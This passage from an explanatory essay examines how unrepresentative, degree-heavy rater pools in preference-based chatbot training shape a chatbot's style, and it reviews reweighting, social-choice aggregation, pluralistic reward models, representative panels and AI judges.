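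Cultural goodwill also affects the roles differently. Suppose a rater without a degree marks the formal answer as better out of deference, but would rather receive the plain one. The choice is misleading as evidence of what that person enjoys, but it counts as a vote whatever the reason behind it, just as an election counts the votes of people who follow a newspaper's advice.

Coyne would leave most questions of style to the designers. Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral has no factually correct answer. The company owns the product and has a reputation to protect. Raters may know more about what customers like, but the company has no moral duty to consult them. But on politically contested questions, Coyne thinks developers should seek binding input from a representative group.

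This argument is persuasive for a chatbot's own voice, which is like a newspaper's house style, but less so for text that users send under their own names. A retirement card represents the person who signs it and hardly affects the reputation of the chatbot's developer. Style can also affect who gets good service. A chatbot that understood African American Language less well than mainstream English would serve its speakers worse.

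A developer cannot consistently keep its designers in control and also rely on the raters' authority, because screening raters for agreement removes the independence that authority requires. Raters told only that answers should be "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may also not know whether to apply company policy, their own views or the public's, and different raters will guess differently. Coyne also warns that a company may advertise its raters' independent judgement while keeping control, which makes it look less responsible for the results than it is. Coyne proposes collecting feedback on each quality separately, for instance from experts on facts and from a representative group on politics.

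### Practised judges

Using raters' judgments as evidence of quality assumes that some people judge better than others. The classic defence of this idea is David Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who tasted wine from a barrel. One detected a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and people laughed at both until someone emptied the barrel and found an old key on a leather thong. Hume argued that good critics need similarly fine perception, developed through practice and comparison, as well as good sense and freedom from prejudice. He took the shared verdict of such critics to be the standard of taste.

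Bourdieu's theory gives reasons to distrust Hume's critics. Practice and comparison take leisure and schooling, so the people who meet his conditions will mostly come from the educated class. Their agreement may show only that they had the same training. Misrecognition would also lead them to believe they are unprejudiced.

Hume's story is convincing because the key proves the tasters right, but judgements of style can seldom be checked this way. His case for practised judges is strong where there is a check, as with a factual error or a contradiction between sentences. The creative-writing graduates' objection to clichés falls somewhere in between. Hume's other test was whether a work keeps pleasing people in different ages and countries, as Homer's had. A follower of Bourdieu could reply that schools kept Homer in circulation. In any case, the test can't be applied to an answer a chatbot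 has just written.

Hume also accepted that some differences in taste are nobody's fault. He thought a reader might love Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty, and that people naturally prefer works that reflect the customs of their own time and country. He did not count class among these differences, but a developer could when people without degrees understand why graduates object to an answer and still prefer that answer.

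### Reweighting the raters

If the target is the population's taste, the simplest correction is to count some raters more than others. Survey researchers give each group a weight:

weight = group's share of the population/group's share of the pool

Each rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the raters. This is 0.42/0.84, or 0.5, for degree holders and 0.58/0.16, or 3.625, for other people. If 1,000 raters make one choice each, and the 840 degree holders choose A 588 times while the 160 others choose it 64 times, those choices count as 294 and 232 after weighting. The total is 526 out of 1,000, or 52.6 percent, the same as in the population. The developer trains a reward model this way by multiplying the penalty for each record by the rater's weight.

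The cost is precision, since 160 people now supply 58 percent of the result. A standard formula estimates how many equally weighted raters would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights)

Here that is 1,000²/(840 × 0.5² + 160 × 3.625²), or about 430. The typical random error in A's share rises from about 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points. That increase is worth accepting to remove a skew of 12.6 points, but it would not be if graduates and other people hardly differed.

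Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, get a similar effect by scaling the weights up, rounding them to whole numbers and repeating each record that many times. Doubling the weights in the example gives 1 and 7.25, so each choice by someone without a degree would appear seven times. A would then win 52.9 percent of the comparisons, slightly off target because of the rounding.

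The researchers tested the method on simulated raters who labelled 3,000 real tweets as offensive or not. Half of the simulated population was more inclined to see offence than the other half. The researchers trained some language models on balanced labels, some on labels that overrepresented the less easily offended people, and some on unbalanced labels corrected by copying. With unbalanced labels, the models' estimates of how many people would find a tweet offensive became less accurate as the difference between the two groups grew. Copying mostly corrected this. But the models' yes-or-no classifications were about equally accurate on all the datasets. For hate speech, which was rarer, copying did not clearly help except on tweets that divided the raters.

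That difference matters for chatbots because training with a weak penalty for drifting from the original model mostly teaches them to give the answer the majority prefers. In the example, the majority prefers A, the formal answer, with or without the weights, so reweighting reduces its lead but the chatbot would still usually give it.

Reweighting also fails if the raters are unusual members of their groups. People without degrees who apply for online writing work and pass a quiz on style may like formal prose more than other people without degrees do. Suppose raters without degrees choose A 50 percent of the time, but people without degrees in the general population choose it 40 percent of the time. A then wins 66.8 percent of comparisons before weighting and 58.4 percent after it. The weights remove 8.4 points of a 14.2-point skew, and the developer can't detect the other 5.8 points from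 the data. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter point out that weighting works only if the developer has recorded the characteristics that affect both who becomes a rater and what they choose. Some crowdworkers also give false answers about themselves to protect their privacy.

To correct for class origin as well as education, a developer would need to know the raters' parents' occupations and how common each combination of education and parental occupation is in the population. Survey researchers have methods for handling many characteristics at once. *Raking* adjusts the weights until the totals for each characteristic match known figures, without needing figures for every combination. Another method uses a statistical model to estimate each small group's opinion, then averages the estimates by the groups' shares of the population. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2026), a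 course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter write that machine-learning researchers "typically don't" correct unrepresentative samples. One reason they give is that such projects usually collect only about three labels per item, too few to represent a population on any single item.

Weighting also cannot supply the authority that Coyne describes. Counting 160 self-selected people 3.6 times each may improve the estimate of what the public likes, but those people still were not randomly selected from the public.

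### How one score combines different tastes

Even with a perfectly representative pool of raters, a single reward model has to combine the tastes of people who disagree. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that ordinary training does this by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the other possible answers.

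Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Suppose a reward model can give each answer any score. If it predicts that an answer will win less often on average than it does, raising that answer's score improves the fit. At the best fit, therefore, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the answers by Borda count.

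This is simple majority rule when there are only two answers, but the result can be surprising when there are more. Suppose raters compare three retirement cards, one restrained, one bland and one rhyming. Seventy percent of raters rank them in that order. The other 30 percent rank the bland card first, then the rhyming one, then the restrained one. If every pair comes up equally often, the restrained card wins 70 percent of its comparisons. The bland card wins 65 percent, because it wins 30 percent of its comparisons with the restrained card and all of its comparisons with the rhyming one.

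If a second rhyming card is added that differs from the first by one word, the restrained card still wins 70 percent of the time, but the bland card's average rises to 77 percent because there is another card it usually beats. The reward model now scores the bland card highest, although no rater has changed their mind and 70 percent prefer the restrained card to it. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies are common when a language model writes the candidates, and that the Borda count favours widely acceptable answers over those that some people love and others dislike. A chatbot's smooth, inoffensive style could therefore come partly from the way training combines tastes, and may not be the style any class likes best.

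Developers who collect several judgements per pair often keep only the majority's choice. This changes the ranking rule, so that answers rank by how many head-to-head comparisons they win. In the example, the restrained card would win every comparison.

Ordinary choices also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on college. Eighty percent of its users have high incomes. Suppose that reading about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, inconveniences each high-income user by one unit and benefits each low-income user by 20. For every 100 users, the total loss is 80 units and the total gain is 400, but 80 percent of the choices go against including the information. The researchers proved that no method using only anonymous choices can always recover the average benefit, even with unlimited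 data. Weighting by income group would not help here if 80 percent of the users really do have high incomes.

Their own method, *distributional preference learning*, at least detects such disagreement. Instead of one score, the reward model gives each answer a mean μ and a spread σ. The probability that a rater chooses A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B))/√(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A wide spread means that an answer's value seems to depend on something missing from the data, such as who was judging it. One pair of answers can't separate the mean from the spread, so the model learns the difference from patterns across many comparisons.

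The researchers tested the method on data from Anthropic in which some raters had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless. The text alone could account for 89 percent of the variation in value in the helpfulness data, 77 percent in the harmlessness data and 53 percent in the two combined, so the method had detected the mixture without any labels. They then scored each answer by the low end of its range, which penalises answers that divide opinion. With one version of the method, the reward model scored a harmful answer higher than a safe one for 13 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, compared with 25 percent for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness fell only slightly.

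For taste, the method could show that raters disagree about rhyming cards, but not that the disagreement follows class. It would also measure disagreement only within the rater pool, not in the wider population. Caution has a different effect on taste than on safety, because penalising every answer that people disagree about would make the chatbot even blander.

### Serving the worst-off group

Another approach gives priority to whichever group the chatbot serves worst. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues train a separate reward model for each group. They repeatedly check which group's reward model gives the chatbot's answers the lowest average score, then adjust the chatbot to raise that score. If nobody has recorded the groups, the method infers them from raters' choices. It starts with two reward models, assigns each rater to the one that better predicts that rater's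 choices, retrains both and repeats.

The test of max-min training used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups that wanted different kinds of answers. With equal groups, an ordinary reward model correctly predicted 67 percent of one group's choices and 70 percent of the other's. When one group was six times as large, close to the ratio in the example pool, accuracy was 72 percent for the majority and 45 percent for the minority, which is worse than guessing. A chatbot trained on the unequal groups' feedback beat the starting model 55 percent of the time by the majority's standards and 48 percent by the minority's. With max-min training, it won 58 and 60 percent of the time. The test used only 50 requests, so some of these gaps could be due to chance, and simulated groups are much more uniform than real social classes.

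The method also depends on where the developer sets zero for each group's scores, which the data cannot determine. Pairwise choices reveal only the gap between two scores. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) states that even unlimited comparisons recover a person's values only "up to an additive shift". This doesn't matter while each group's scores stay separate, but it does when a developer asks which group's score is lower.

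In the running example, degree holders score A higher than B by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and other people score A lower than B by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Suppose the chatbot writes A with probability p and there is no penalty for drift. If B counts as zero for both groups, degree holders average 0.85p and the others average −0.41p. The others are worse off unless p is zero, so the chatbot should never write A. If A counts as zero for both groups, degree holders are worse off if the chatbot ever writes B, so it should always write A. The table shows the solution for these and three other conventions, all of which fit the raters' choices equally well.

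| What counts as zero | Best share of A |
|---|---|
| The formal answer, A, for both groups | 100% |
| Each group's favourite answer | 68% |
| The midpoint of each group's two scores | 50% |
| Each group's less favoured answer | 32% |
| The plain answer, B, for both groups | 0% |

A developer therefore has to decide what counts as a bad outcome for a group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) compares each group's outcome with the best one available for that group, which resembles the second row. That standard is reasonable, but it is a judgement about fairness that the raters did not supply.

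The groups' scores may also use different scales. If people without degrees choose less consistently because they are rushed, their scores will be closer together, and the method will treat them as having less at stake. Group size doesn't count, so splitting people into more groups can change the answer. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) also considers maximising the average across groups and Nash welfare, a compromise between the two aims. An average weighted by population does not depend on the zero points. In the example it is 0.42 × 0.85 − 0.58 × 0.41, or about 0.12 in favour of A, so a chatbot that maximised it would always write A. But using this average still requires one point to mean the same to everyone.

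### Separate rewards for different people

These compromises are necessary only if everyone receives the same answer. A developer could keep a separate reward model for each group and apply the one that fits the user. If the chatbot always wrote A for degree holders and B for other people, 64.2 percent of people would get the answer they prefer (0.42 × 0.70 + 0.58 × 0.60), compared with 52.6 percent if it wrote A for everyone. More than a third would still get the answer they like less, because education is a weak guide to one person's taste.

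Sorting users by class has other drawbacks. Someone without a degree may need formal prose most when applying for a job, as the Black Americans who wanted mainstream English for email recognised. A chatbot that gave plain answers to people with little schooling and polished ones to graduates would help reproduce the difference Bourdieu described. It would also have to ask users about their education or guess it.

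Learning each person's own preferences avoids such sorting but needs more data. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment*, it is impossible to cluster unlabelled users who supply only one comparison each. Letting people say whether they want a formal or a plain answer needs less data, but it only helps users who know what to ask for and leaves everyone else with the default.

Separate reward models can be small. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained one to recognise behaviour that suits the customs of 19 cultures. Their smaller, 0.6-billion-parameter version picked slightly better answers on their test than a general reward model with 70 billion parameters. But an AI system both scored the model's training data and graded that test, and written customs are easier to specify than a class's taste in prose.

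*Jury learning*, a 2022 method that Coyne discusses, makes the choice of whose judgments count explicit. It predicts how every rater in a dataset would judge a text, then lets the developer decide which groups should determine the result and in what proportions. The same predictions could serve a jury that matches the population or one made up entirely of poets. This is more open than ordinary training, which pools labels from unrepresentative contractors and so, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), applies a rule for combining preferences that nobody chose.

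### Recruiting a different panel

A developer can also recruit the people it means to represent. Meta's Community Alignment dataset is the largest attempt so far. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the researchers first surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models did.

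This exposed a problem that better recruitment cannot solve. When a developer takes several answers from one model in the usual way, they tend to be alike, so raters cannot show what else they would have liked. The researchers therefore prompted the model to write deliberately different answers, then collected almost 200,000 comparisons from people in the five countries. Most of the intended differences were in values. To learn about class and taste, researchers would also need answers that differ in manner, such as a restrained retirement card and a rhyming one.

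In 2025 OpenAI asked a smaller panel of more than 1,000 people around the world to rank answers to contentious requests and explain their rankings. It then compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI revised some passages where they did not. Because the company decided which disagreements to act on, the participants gave evidence but did not hold authority, in Coyne's terms. A panel of this size spread over many countries also includes very few working-class people from any one country.

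People can decline to join a panel, just as they can decline to answer a survey. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter doubt that a random sample of the public would agree to label data for AI, and note that it is increasingly hard to recruit representative samples for ordinary surveys. A panel may therefore still need weights, but they would be smaller than 3.625, with a smaller loss of precision per rater.

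### Whether AI judges help

Human panels are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have language models judge answers instead. Two studies from November 2026 suggest that this mainly changes whose standards developers tacitly adopt, even though a model has no class background of its own.

Both used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news article summaries written by 16 computer systems. Three experts in summarisation and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen2.5 rate the same summaries and compared its scores with each group's average. The table shows the correlations for the largest version, which has 32 billion parameters.

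| Criterion | AI judge and experts | AI judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The AI judge agreed moderately with the experts and hardly at all with the crowdworkers. From the smallest version of the judge to the largest, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers stayed near zero. The crowdworkers agreed with one another, so they were not answering at random, but the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the AI judge's did.

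The crowd's ratings are poor evidence of any taste in summaries, so they don't establish a clash between educated and popular taste. The system that wrote a summary explained about 1 percent of the variation in the ratings, while the article being summarised explained 11 to 16 percent. The crowdworkers may have been rating the news story more than the summary. The experts also followed a different procedure, in which they saw one another's first scores before rating again. Narayanan concludes only that the two groups are not interchangeable, and that saying an AI judge agrees with humans means little without specifying which humans.

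Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 against the expert ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models scored 0.48 to 0.64 on three criteria, but −0.42 and −0.11 on fluency. The researchers' instructions may have contributed to the low fluency scores. They told the judges to look for formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case, so the judges may have marked down every text for a minor matter of style. Unlike a correlation, the researchers' measure also penalises a judge that is consistently harsher than the experts, which may be one reason Narayanan found better agreement on fluency.

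Haldar and colleagues then trained simple predictors to estimate the experts' ratings from the judges' internal activity. These estimates usually agreed with the experts better than the judges' own scores did, and agreement on fluency rose to about 0.6. The internal activity evidently contained information about quality that was missing from the scores. Some of the improvement may be specific to this collection, because summaries of the same articles appeared in both the training and the test data.

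One advantage of AI judges over a large pool of raters is that the developer can write down the standard they apply. Coyne describes a variant in which a representative group of people chooses the principles and a language model applies them to millions of answers. But the model still has to interpret words such as "clear" and "appropriate", and it learned their meaning from text that has its own class associations. Asking the model to answer as a person without a degree isn't a safe alternative, because Elle found that such prompts did not reliably bring reward models closer to that group. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter object more generally that nobody can check simulated people without data from real ones.

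The method Haldar and colleagues used on expert ratings suggests a more modest role for AI judges. A developer could collect ratings from a few hundred people without degrees and train a similar predictor on them to estimate how such people would rate many more answers. The developer would have to test those estimates against ratings from other people without degrees, and repeat the test whenever the model began writing in a new style.
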